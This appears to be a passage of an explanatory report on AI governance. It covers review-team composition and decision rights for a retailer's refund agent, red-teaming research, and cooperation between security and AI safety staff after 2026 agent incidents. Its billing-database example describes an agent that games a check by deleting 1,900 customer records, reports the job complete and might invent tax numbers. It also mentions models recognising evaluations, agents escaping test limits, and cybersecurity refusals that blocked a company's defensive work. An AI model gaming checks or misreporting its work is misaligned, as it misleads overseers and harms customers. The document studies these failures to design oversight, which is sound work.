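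On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced another security sprint, this time with researchers from the security firm Cathedral, who will use OpenAI's models to challenge the company's defences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) also reported that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers had joined the previous sprint and that the company planned to more than quadruple its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws. OpenAI had not given the new amounts or a start date for the sprint. The article also cited a Reuters report in which people familiar with the company said that, before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, nobody had regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments for testing models. OpenAI told Reuters that it now regularly reviews its internal tools.

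On 6 November OpenAI brought in a second firm, Hacktron, to examine the connections between its systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). These connections deserve attention because the summer's agents had crossed from one company into another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring once its own staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release.

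The Cathedral sprint could provide stronger evidence than anything OpenAI has published so far, because its researchers will attack systems that the company's own agents have already searched. If OpenAI reports how many serious flaws they find and how long each fix takes to reach every server, outsiders will have a first measure of what the continuous testing misses.

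## Choosing the team and giving it authority

The improvement cycle depends on people who notice problems and people with the authority to act on them. At the kitchenware retailer, Maria Lind accepted the refund risk on the advice of one security specialist. That was reasonable for a loss of about $14,000 from her own budget, but it would not be for a change that could expose customers' home addresses, because neither of them knows privacy law or has much idea what a stranger might do with an address.

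Companies fill such gaps with a multidisciplinary team, a standing group from several professions that reviews an AI system and advises or decides on it. They have to choose the team's members and define its decision rights, meaning its stated authority to approve, delay or stop something. Even well-chosen members achieve little if they first hear about a launch on the day it happens.

### What each member can see

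All the faults in this table could occur in the retailer's refund agent.

| Member | What they know | A fault they could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | How the model reacts to changes in wording, data and version | The agent refuses a false claim once but gives in when the customer repeats it five times; the permanent tests use single emails, so they all pass |
| Security engineer | How an attacker gets from one system into the next | The payment system sends its password-reset links to the support mailbox, which the agent reads |
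| Privacy or legal specialist | What laws, contracts and the company's own promises allow | The model's supplier keeps customers' emails for a year, but the retailer promises to delete them after 30 days |
| Product owner | What the system is for and what will change soon | A January sale will triple returns, so the agent will reach its $2,000 daily limit by mid-morning and staff will rush the rest |
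| Expert in the field of use, here cookware | What a customer's report means in practice | A customer writes that the lid flew off a pressure cooker; the agent refunds her and closes the case, and nobody considers a recall |
| Customer support | What people really write in about | When someone returns a gift, the agent tells them what it cost |
| Human-factors or ethics specialist | How people behave around the system and who suffers from its errors | Staff have seen 200 correct suggestions in a row and now approve large refunds without reading them |
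| Representative of affected people | What the system's mistakes do to the people it deals with | The agent confirms a customer's new address to anyone with her order number, including the man she moved to get away from |

The other members would probably miss most of these faults because they never come across the relevant facts. The security engineer has no reason to read the privacy notice, and the lawyer doesn't know where the password-reset links go. The cookware expert could spot the pressure-cooker problem without knowing anything about AI.

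Team members also need information from one another. In an article for the privacy association IAPP, Collibra's head of data privacy described how this works at the data-management company. Most of the lawyers cannot judge the quality of a model's training data, so they ask the analysts. The analysts cannot start building until the lawyers have decided which data they may use. Both groups need the business sponsor to explain which decisions will be based on the model's output. Human resources joins when a system uses employees' data.

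A retailer with 400 employees will not have eight such specialists. One of its two engineers covers the model, its only lawyer covers privacy, and it pays an adviser from a domestic-abuse charity by the half-day. It decides whom to invite by asking who could get hurt and how badly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, similarly suggests in its guidance for bank examiners that AI systems be classified by their potential consequences, authority and degree of human oversight. It notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the refund agent should have a fuller team than a more sophisticated model that writes the retailer's product descriptions.

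### NIST's provisions and Microsoft's red team

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of its risk management framework that lists what organisations should achieve, calls for diverse and multidisciplinary perspectives in all four functions. NIST's reasoning is that people in a diverse team share their ideas and assumptions more openly, which gives them more chances to notice problems. Several provisions turn this into something an auditor could check:

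- Govern 2.1 asks for documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication.
- Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risks.
- Govern 3.1 wants a diverse team to inform those decisions, and its examples of diversity include disciplines, experience and demographics.
- Map 1.2 asks for people from several disciplines, including experts in the field of use and in user experience, and for a record of their participation.
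- Measure 1.3 wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Organisations should also consult users, field experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

These provisions require less than they seem to. A company can satisfy Govern 3.1 by consulting a diverse team and then ignoring it, since the team only informs the decision. The last clause of Measure 1.3 lets a company with a high risk tolerance consult almost no one. NIST does not say which team member may stop a release, so each company has to decide that itself.

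The wording of Govern 3.1 may also change. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 2.0 is still a draft, so a company that quotes Govern 3.1 in its own policy should check the final text. The practical reasons for inviting a lawyer and a support worker don't depend on the wording.

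Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 and describes it as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and "responsible AI", which includes harms such as biased or dangerous answers. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Kumar, Zunger and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from tests of more than 100 products, including that automation helps testers cover more ground and that human judgement remains crucial.

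The paper identifies three things people contribute to testing. Subject experts can tell whether a medical answer is dangerous. People with cultural competence know what a reply would mean to speakers of another language. Emotional intelligence helps a tester judge how a chatbot should treat someone in distress. On such questions, the team works with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The paper also reports that breaking an AI system does not require advanced mathematics, which makes it easier to include testers from other fields.

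Microsoft's red team looks for risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams. This keeps the testers independent of the people whose work they criticise, but their findings are useful only if a product team has a reason to act on them. The paper is the team's own account of its work and does not compare the team with one that has a narrower range of skills, so it cannot show how many faults the extra skills uncovered.

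### The evidence on mixed teams is thin

An experiment could show whether mixed teams find more faults than teams made up only of security engineers. Researchers would give one team of each kind the same AI system and the same number of hours, then compare the faults they found. Most of the available research consists of interviews instead, which provide only indirect evidence.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of attack prompts. None reported working on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, which may be one reason there is so little data on mixed teams. The practitioners' backgrounds affected whether they treated red teaming as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. A person's training seems to change how they search, but the interviews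 cannot show whether it changes how much they find.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release. Those users might well have spotted the risks earlier, but no company in the study had asked them.

The closest thing to an experiment is *PersonaTeaming* (2025), in which a language model wrote attacks in the role of characters such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. Used alone, personas of ordinary users produced more varied attacks than the baseline method, but the attacks succeeded less often. When the researchers combined personas of expert testers with another method of varying the attacks, the successful attacks used a wider range of strategies. The researchers warned that such personas can be stereotypical and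 are far from capturing real expertise. The results suggest that more variety does not necessarily lead to more successful attacks, and that it matters which people a team adds.

The importance of choosing the right people is clearest when a team lacks a skill altogether. A team without a Yoruba speaker cannot tell whether a Yoruba answer is harmful, however many engineers it has. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that qualified testers are scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and that several standard sets of test prompts exist only in English. It cites earlier work in which models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns of an English conversation than at the first turn, and up to 195% more vulnerable when the testers also switched to other languages.

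At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a panellist, Dillahunt, said that involving community members early greatly improves the chance of anticipating harms. This is an informed judgment based on experience designing technology with communities, rather than a measured result.

A company can collect its own evidence by having reviewers list faults separately before they talk. Suppose one security engineer finds 12 faults in a day and a second finds 11, of which 9 are the same, for a total of 14. If a support worker takes the second engineer's place and finds only 7, with 1 in common, the total is 18. The support worker finds fewer faults than the second engineer but adds 6 new ones instead of 2. The company should also compare how serious the faults are, since one stolen credential matters more than seven awkward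 phrases.

### A committee or reviewers in each team

A standing committee applies the same standard to every product and can notice when several teams have made the same mistake. Its members don't depend on the product's success. But it usually sees a system late, when the design is hard to change, and it knows only what the product team tells it.

Reviewers who sit in the product teams hear about risky ideas early. They understand the system better, and developers can more easily ask them quick questions. But as they get to know their colleagues, they may become reluctant to delay their launch. Few companies can also afford to put a lawyer and a human-factors specialist in every team.

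Many companies will want some of both. In *A multistage, interdisciplinary approach to AI assessments*, Flores recommends several small specialist reviews over a system's life, coordinated by a central council. Ren and colleagues likewise recommend red teaming throughout development. Writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, Bhavya Jain warns that governance committees drawn from several departments often fail when they lack clear roles and a place in the development process. A large firm could put security reviewers in its riskiest product teams, have them report to the committee and rotate them every year or so. The retailer has one important agent, so it needs only a group of six who meet when one of its triggers goes off.

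### Advice, votes and vetoes

An advisory team is quick and leaves one person clearly responsible. But it depends on that person listening, so it fails when they are under pressure to launch, which is when advice matters most.

Votes and vetoes both give members real power, but they fail in different ways. Suppose five members review a release that is in fact safe, and each has a 10% chance of objecting wrongly, independently of the others. If any member can veto it, the chance that someone blocks it is

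1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

A company that gave everyone a veto would stop two in five of its safe releases. PHP's security team had a similar difficulty with its consensus rule. If blocking instead requires a majority of three people, the chance of stopping a safe release falls below 1%.

The same majority rule is dangerous when a release has a fault that only one member understands. The lawyer may be right that the agent exposes addresses and still lose the vote four to one. The company brought in different professions because they know different things, but a vote gives the lawyer's view of privacy no more weight than the engineer's. The lawyer might persuade two colleagues in the meeting, but then the result depends on how well the lawyer argues.

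A limited veto avoids much of this. The lawyer may stop a release over personal data but not because the refund policy seems too generous. The lawyer has to give a written reason and say what evidence would remove the objection. The stop ends after a fixed time unless someone more senior extends it. False alarms then delay a release by days instead of months, and a single expert can still prevent a serious mistake.

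### Reviews in sequence or together

Five reviews of five working days each take five weeks if each reviewer waits for the one before, or one week if all five start on the same day. Either way, the reviews take 25 reviewer-days of work, though parallel review can add to that.

| Outcome | Sequence: working days | Sequence: reviewer-days | Parallel: working days | Parallel: reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
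| Everyone approves | 25 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| The first reviewer on the list rejects the proposal outright | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| The third reviewer demands a change, and each colleague who has already finished needs a day to recheck | 27 | 27 | 6 | 29 |

The last row excludes the time needed to make the change, and its figure for sequential review includes each reviewer's recheck, done one after the other. Parallel review is still much faster, but it wastes 20 reviewer-days when a proposal was hopeless from the start.

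The reviewers may also contradict each other. In an example from Flores, the privacy team wants certain data moved into a separate table, while the security team approves the transfer from the original table as long as the company encrypts it. The project's sponsor then has two sets of instructions and no way to choose between them. Flores's council would settle the conflict, issue one list of changes and set deadlines for each review. Jain goes further and wants privacy, security and legal staff to review systems together, because separate reviews miss risks that span more than one of these areas.

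Handing engineers decisions they did not help make can lead to extra rounds of rework when the design does not fit the rules. *Privy* (2025) cites research in which engineers carried out what legal or compliance teams had decided without helping to define what privacy should mean for the product.

A short screening before the parallel reviews removes most of the waste. Collibra decides whether to approve each proposed use before its analysts may work with the data. If the retailer's lawyer and specialist each spend half a day on such a screening, a hopeless proposal takes up one reviewer-day instead of 25, and a good one takes six working days.

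Faster reviews don't reduce the labour. Giving 50 changes a year a full-team review would take 1,250 reviewer-days, the work of five or six people. A company should therefore reserve the full team, like the full improvement cycle, for its listed triggers.

### Whom the team answers to

A team that reports to the head of product gets information early and can have its decisions carried out quickly, but the head of product earns praise and bonuses for launches. A security chief has less reason to hurry, but may care more about stolen data than about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and may refuse launches too readily because the benefits go to someone else. The board can overrule both, though it meets only a few times a year and its members may know little about AI.

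The reporting line matters more when the reviewers are junior, because a junior tester is unlikely to win an argument with a vice-president. The people Ren and colleagues interviewed were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. Ren and colleagues also describe testers being marginalised and organisations resisting their findings.

The simplest arrangement is for the team to report to a senior executive who is not judged on the launch, and to have the right to write to the board when that executive overrules it. At the retailer, that executive is Karen Doyle, the chief operating officer. A frontier lab needs a stronger version, because a serious failure there could harm millions of people who never bought its product. Its board should have a member who understands the tests and can call a meeting within a day.

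### A table of decision rights

The retailer writes its decision rights down before anyone disagrees about a particular release.

| Decision | Must consult | Decides | Who can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the agent's instructions | Nobody, if the permanent tests pass | Either engineer | Security specialist, until the tests pass |
| Raise a refund limit | Security specialist and finance | Lind, up to $5,000 a day; Doyle above that | Security specialist, for five working days |
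| Add a tool or permission | The whole team | Doyle | Security specialist or lawyer, each within their own field, for ten working days |
| Accept a risk to customers' safety or privacy | Lawyer and a representative of the people affected | Doyle | Lawyer, for ten working days |
| Switch the agent off in an emergency | Nobody | Whoever leads the support desk that day | Nobody |
| Switch it back on | Engineers and security specialist | Lind | Security specialist, until the team knows the cause |
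| Overrule a delay | The person who imposed it | Chief executive, who tells the board in writing | The board |

Stopping the agent is deliberately easier than starting it again. A needless stop slows refunds for a few hours, but staff who need permission to stop the agent may wait too long.

Each decision belongs to one person because, if six people sign a release, each can assume that another checked the difficult part. Jain recommends naming a risk owner for each phase, such as privacy staff for data collection and security staff for deployment. That helps with routine work, but phase owners can miss risks that span several phases or belong to none, so somebody still has to accept the residual risk of the whole system. The Next Web reported a similar gap at a much larger company, OpenAI, which had not said who signs off on assessments of catastrophic risk.

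### One release meeting

On Tuesday 8 December, a week after Lind accepted the refund risk, the retailer's team meets to discuss a new permission. Lind wants the agent to be able to change the delivery address on orders that have not shipped. In the weeks before Christmas, customers request about 45 such changes a day, and staff get to a third of them too late. So 15 parcels a day go to the wrong place, at $20 each, or $300 a day.

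The engineer reports that the agent handled 197 of 200 ordinary requests correctly. In the other three, the customer had two open orders and the agent changed the wrong one. It will now ask which order the customer means.

The security specialist is more worried about theft. The testers sent 300 fraudulent requests and redirected 6 parcels, a rate of 2%. A stolen restaurant order would cost far more than a wrongful refund, so the specialist wants the agent to handle only orders under $100, and Lind agrees.

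The lawyer then reads out the agent's confirmation message. It contains both the old address and the new one, so anyone who obtains it learns where the customer lives. The charity's adviser explains that a violent former partner may still know a woman's email password and could read the message without stealing anything. Nobody has tested whether the agent gives out addresses. The support desk leader points out that customers who get no confirmation will write again, and suggests confirming the change without repeating either address.

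The engineer, the specialist and Lind wanted to launch the next day with the shorter message and the $100 limit. The lawyer and the adviser wanted to wait, and the support leader was undecided. A vote would probably have favoured the launch, although the three people in favour had not thought about addresses until ten minutes earlier.

The lawyer uses the right to delay and names two conditions for ending the delay. The database must hide stored addresses from the agent, and 500 new attempts to extract one must all fail. Lind objects that the second condition is arbitrary, because even 500 failures would not prove that the true success rate of such attempts is zero. The lawyer replies that hiding the addresses provides the protection, and the test checks whether the engineers hid them everywhere, including in couriers' notes.

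Doyle decides before the meeting ends. From the next morning, the agent will draft address changes and staff will approve them. Each approval takes about a minute, for a total of about 45 minutes a day. This prevents most of the misdirected parcels without letting the agent send confirmations. Because staff may start approving drafts without reading them, the support leader will add a few false requests each day and count how many they approve.

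| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent changes delivery addresses on orders that have not shipped |
| Decision | Delayed; the agent drafts changes and staff approve them from 9 December |
| Decided by | Karen Doyle, chief operating officer |
| Conditions for automatic changes | Stored addresses hidden from the agent; 500 new attempts to extract one all fail; orders under $100 only |
| Objection from Maria Lind | The test standard is arbitrary, and the delay uses staff time in the busiest month |
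| Request from the charity's adviser | Let customers block all address changes by email; engineers to answer in writing by 15 January |
| Not tested | Requests in languages other than English; long exchanges of emails |
| Next decision | 16 December, or earlier if the engineers meet the conditions |

The objections are as useful as the decision. If the lawyer's delays prevent nothing over a year, Doyle will have grounds to narrow that right. If an address leaks through a long exchange of emails, anyone reading the record will see that the team knew it had not tested for this.

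### Token membership and the appearance of safety

The charity's adviser could easily have had no influence. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which companies consulted users or advocacy groups but gave them no power over the decision or how to interpret the results, and note that affected communities are often left out altogether. At the retailer, the adviser has no veto but is entitled to a written answer by a fixed date. The company pays for the adviser's time, sends the papers in advance and counts how often the adviser's comments change a release. If that number is still zero after ten meetings, either the adviser has nothing to add or nobody is listening, and Doyle should find out which.

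Dillahunt's approach goes further and shares decision-making power with community members before the main choices are fixed. This takes time, and a company has to decide who can speak for thousands of customers who disagree. A charity adviser who knows a great deal about domestic abuse may know very little about the problems of blind customers.

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make the more fundamental criticism that the available methods cannot guarantee a model's safety, because training on human preferences leaves gaps and testing cannot cover every input. Companies still have to reassure customers and regulators, so they carry out and announce routines such as red teaming. They believe these routines did more to make claims about safety acceptable than the methods' actual capabilities did. They ask whether this influenced President Biden's executive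 order on AI, since rescinded, which gave red teaming a prominent role.

They also criticise the choice of testers. Citing a survey of earlier research, they report that the experts come mostly from universities and AI companies, while crowd workers tend to test for the easiest flaws. Repeating the tests may not widen their coverage if the company assembles the red team the same way each time. Companies often publish too little about the results for outsiders to tell whose problems the testers didn't look for.

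Their paper is a conceptual argument with no new data. It does not show that any regulator believed a safety claim because of red teaming, or would have acted differently without it. In the survey they rely on, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and Sinha take the more moderate view that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The criticism of narrow teams is the stronger half of Spelda and Stritecky's case, since it fits what the 22 practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. Adding members would not make a team's tests a guarantee of safety, as Spelda and Stritecky accept. It could even make matters worse, because a varied panel makes an unsupported safety claim sound more convincing.

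Their main remedy is to use small, specialised models where possible. One of their examples is a model that LinkedIn adapted to match candidates with jobs. A narrow task is easier to test, and the people it affects are easier to identify and invite. This seems sensible, but Spelda and Stritecky offer no security tests of such models and say only that the models' safety is "arguably" more manageable. A small model that handled only the retailer's refunds would still read emails from strangers, so a prompt injection could still succeed.

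A company can avoid some of the theatre by being careful about what it says in public. If the retailer announced that outside experts had reviewed its agent, the statement would be true, but it would mislead customers unless the retailer also said that it had not yet answered the adviser's request for a way to block address changes.

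## Getting cybersecurity and AI safety specialists to work together

The kitchenware retailer's review team includes an engineer who knows how the rented model reacts to different wordings, but nobody there trains models. Frontier labs do, and they usually employ two groups who worry about what an agent might do. Security specialists study how a person or program gains access it should not have. AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm, including by pursuing aims nobody intended. After agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026, the two professions disagreed publicly about what had gone wrong.

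### What each profession studies and trusts

A security specialist usually starts with an adversary who wants the weights or the customer database, and works out which accounts, machines and permissions the adversary would have to get past. The specialist treats the model as one more program on the network. A model with no route to the database can't damage it, whether an outsider has hijacked the model or it has gone wrong by itself.

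A safety researcher starts with the model. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others, but a model may learn something other than what they intended. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue its developers' intended aims. After an incident, the researcher wants to know what the model was trying to achieve, how often it would do the same again, and whether a more capable successor would do it more skilfully. Some safety researchers also work on AI control, which means limiting the damage an agent can do even if its aims are wrong, and which looks a lot like security to a security specialist.

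The term "AI security" adds to the confusion. Many security staff take it to mean using AI for defence, or protecting AI tools and weights from attackers. Some safety researchers use it to mean protecting people from the AI system.

The two groups also rely on different evidence. Security specialists read logs, which record events such as an account opening a file at a particular time. Safety researchers also want the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report on the summer's break-in contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from employees. He thought OpenAI was wrong to see its problem as mostly prosaic.

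Reasoning traces are weaker evidence than they look. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, a post on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, cites studies in which models produced plausible reasoning that may have had nothing to do with how they reached their answers. If an agent writes that it is hiding something, staff should investigate but not treat the statement as proof.

Repetition is often more informative. Unlike a burglary investigator, a lab can put an agent back in nearly the same situation 200 times and change one detail each time, provided it has kept the model version, the instructions and a copy of the environment. A weakness of this method is that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits Balesni with being among the first to notice that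 models had begun to recognise evaluations.

### One incident, two diagnoses

Suppose a lab uses an agent to maintain its billing database. Each night an automatic check counts the faulty records, and the lab has told the agent to bring the count to zero. On Monday the check finds 1,900 customer records without a tax number. The agent deletes all 1,900 and reports that the job is complete, and the check now finds no faults. On Thursday a customer whose record was deleted asks why no invoice has arrived.

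The security specialist asks why a maintenance agent could delete customer records and finds that an engineer had copied its permissions from an older program. The latest backup was six days old. The specialist removes the right to delete and schedules daily backups, which takes a day. But the agent still treats a count of zero as its goal. Next time it may fill the empty fields with invented tax numbers, which would be much harder for the lab to spot than missing records.

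The safety researcher asks why the agent treated deletion as a repair. Perhaps its training rewarded it for passing an automatic check, regardless of how it did so. The researcher runs the task 200 times on a copy of the database, and in 34 runs, or 17%, the agent passes the check without repairing the records. Further training reduces this to 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5%. At that rate, an agent that faces such a task every night is still almost certain to fail at least once in a year. Its credential also still allows it, or anyone who steals the credential, to delete every customer record.

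It makes sense to adopt both remedies, but how much this helps depends on whether the new permissions block the failures that remain after training. If one of the three remaining failures was a deletion and the other two were invented numbers, the permissions might block only the deletion.

| Measures in place | Chance of failure per night | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
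| Further training only | 1.5% | 99.6% |
| Training and new permissions, if the permissions blocked 95% of the remaining failures | 0.075% | 24% |
| Training and new permissions, which in fact block only deletions | 1.0% | 97% |

A manager who assumed that the protection from two good defences multiplies would expect the result in the middle row but get the result in the last row. The lab still needs a control that catches invented numbers, such as a check of each new tax number against the customer's signed contract. The safety researcher knows that the agent may invent values, and the security specialist knows how to keep the contracts where the agent can't edit them.

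Monday's deletion would not have happened if the agent had had either the right permissions or the right aim, so the lab cannot tell from the incident which problem was the real cause. A more useful question for the next decision is which remedy will still work when the lab installs a more capable agent.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME on 20 October, describes the two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

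A month earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had proposed a middle ground in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that safety researchers largely saw the year's incidents as an alignment crisis that would worsen as agents learned to reason covertly, while security practitioners largely blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions and did not think the agents had reached a new milestone in hacking.

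Kapoor and Narayanan's middle ground is closer to the security side. They regard the incidents as primarily a security problem and think known control methods would have prevented the best-known break-in. They also expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. But they don't think companies can just apply 30-year-old methods to agents, because controls will fall behind unless somebody keeps improving them. They want investment in research on controlling more capable agents, tools that put existing research to use, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

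Their argument about extra money is convincing for a company that has skipped known precautions, since it can reduce its risk cheaply by adopting them. It is less convincing once the company has adopted them, because much then depends on whether controls can keep pace as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that they can. A safety researcher who doubts this will put more weight on alignment, because controls are little use against an agent that can get round them.

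Unlike many safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. But a list of risks contains only the dangers people thought of, and few people at the billing lab would have listed an agent deleting customers to satisfy a check. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

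Some security writers were more annoyed about being left out. Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, argued that technical competence is no substitute for cybersecurity experience and leadership. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that cybersecurity, forensics and incident response were not represented at a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI, whose speakers included Geoffrey Hinton. He agreed that the catastrophic scenarios deserved investigation, and wanted professional investigators to take part.

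In an essay on 27 September, an OpenAI agent-security engineer who posts as Joe wrote that safety researchers have rarely handled incidents and that security staff know little about how models are trained and evaluated. Joe wanted both groups to take part in major decisions about risk, and called for a culture of reasonable paranoia. At the billing lab, a reasonably paranoid engineer who saw the count drop from 1,900 to zero overnight would have asked how the agent did it. An engineer who investigated every clean result that thoroughly would get little else done, so the lab would have to decide which results are surprising enough to check.

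### Why a shared meeting is not enough

Joe's proposal would have helped the billing lab. In ten minutes of conversation, the two specialists might have found both the careless permissions and the risk of invented numbers. But without the authority to make decisions, they could only give advice.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards for the most capable models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. Launch dates can take priority over advice on safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told employees who had raised security warnings that testing had to move quickly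 to keep releases on time.

People from the two professions can also draw different conclusions from the same number. When the billing lab's safety researcher reports that failures have fallen from 17% to 1.5%, the researcher sees a problem mostly solved, while the security specialist thinks about how many failures a 1.5% rate would still produce over 365 nights. If they don't discuss the difference, each may assume that the other has dealt with the remaining risk.

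Their remedies can also conflict. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, on Bruce Schneier's website, gives an example. OpenAI and Anthropic limit what their models will do in cybersecurity, in order to prevent harm. Those limits stopped Hugging Face from using either company's frontier models to analyse an attack on its own systems, so it used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

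*Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that* (simeon_c, 2026) argues, more speculatively, that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse can make it react badly to anything that resembles a forbidden subject, and so cause misaligned behaviour. The argument rests on one incident and a comparison with human trauma, so it is still a hypothesis. A lab could test it by running the same harmless tasks on versions of a model with stronger and weaker safeguards. Safety researchers know how to run that experiment, and security staff could supply realistic defensive tasks for it.

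### Working arrangements that go further

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preventing further incidents would take sustained investment in alignment and control as well as security. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise groups alignment, monitoring, security and incident response together. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that combine a model built to understand what the user means with protected workspaces and a separate check before the agent acts. Showing that the specialists work together would take separate evidence, because a product can have both kinds of protection even if the people responsible for them never meet.

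In a joint threat assessment, the cybersecurity and AI safety specialists go through each way the agent could do damage and ask what would happen if an outsider controlled it, and if it went wrong by itself. At the billing lab, an outsider would probably want to copy the records, while an agent that went wrong by itself would be more likely to corrupt them. A download limit helps only with theft, and checking the records against the contracts helps mainly with corruption. Tighter permissions help with both, so they should come first.

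OpenAI has advertised jobs that combine security and AI safety work. A copy of one listing on JobsGlitch describes a security researcher in Preparedness, a safety research team. The researcher would identify ways that capable future agents could compromise OpenAI, design security controls, and test them with both agent evaluations and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Another listing, for the agent security team, includes both threat modelling and improving safety monitoring. The listings are evidence of what OpenAI intended, and its reorganisation in July may have changed the first role.

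A company that can't employ both kinds of specialist can get help from outside. OpenAI reports working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on problems that involve both agent security and traditional cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and that work continues between launches. OpenAI applied lessons from its biological safeguards to its agents.

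Under shared incident duty, one security specialist and one AI safety researcher are on call at any time. In the first hour of an incident, the security specialist revokes credentials and saves the logs, while the safety researcher saves the model version, instructions and reasoning traces. Without such a plan, the security specialist might wipe a compromised machine and destroy what the researcher needs to reproduce the incident, or the researcher might let the agent keep running to observe it and allow the damage to spread. A sensible rule is to cut off the agent's access first, then copy everything before anyone cleans up.

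Safety staff took part in OpenAI's investigation of the summer's break-in. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, and that Balesni was also involved. This was a single investigation rather than a permanent rota. OpenAI later dismissed all three signatories, who ask for well-defined internal procedures for working with outside experts. Anyone on joint duty needs to know in advance what they may share, and with whom.

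The two teams could exchange staff for three months, with a security engineer running model evaluations while a safety researcher joins the incident team. Both teams would lose some productivity, and three months won't make anyone an expert. But it should be long enough for the researcher to handle a real alert and for the engineer to see how much a test's wording can change the result. A related approach is to hire people who already know some of both fields. In a listing for a cyber red-team specialist, OpenAI asks for a strong foundation in one of the job's two areas and enough fluency in the other to work "across the boundary".

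Security teams tend to rate an incident by the harm it did or could easily have done. Safety researchers also consider what it suggests about the model. If an agent tries to delete 1,900 records and its permissions stop it, a security team may record a minor event in which the control worked, while a safety team may see a serious warning. To put both views on one severity scale, the lab can rate each incident from 0 to 3 for harm and for what it suggests about the model, then let the higher rating determine the response.

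| Event | Harm | What the behaviour suggests | Shared rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password to read old invoices | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent tries to delete 1,900 records, but its permissions stop it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent invents 1,900 tax numbers and reports success | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging the ratings would give the blocked deletion a 1, so probably nobody would investigate it. Using the higher rating means more incidents are rated as serious, so the lab should first apply the scale to last year's events and see whether it has enough people to respond to all the serious ones. In Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), Lisa Thee of the Global Council for Responsible AI wants AI safety to borrow security's practice of defining limits, testing them and proving compliance. A common scale would help staff agree on how serious a breach of those limits is, but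 no frontier lab seems to have published one that covers both professions.

**Agreement on who can halt a test.** Suppose a cybersecurity specialist and an AI safety specialist are on duty during a test, and each has an independent 70% chance of noticing that it has become dangerous. If either can halt it alone, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If both must agree, the chance is 0.7², or 49%. The gap could be wider in practice, because some dangers are visible to only one profession.

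Letting either person act alone also causes more false alarms. If each would wrongly halt 2% of safe tests, a lab that runs 100 safe tests a year can expect about four needless halts. If each halt lasts half a day, the lab loses about two days of testing a year. The extra protection is worth that delay, provided the lab does not punish people for honest mistakes. As with the retailer's agent, restarting should be harder than stopping, so it should need both people's signatures, or a named executive's if they disagree.

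The group in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* recommends safeguards, which is a different power from halting a running test. Before a test begins, a lab should assign the power to halt it and rehearse using that power, as the retailer did with its refund switch, both during office hours and at night.

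## Building secure habits among developers

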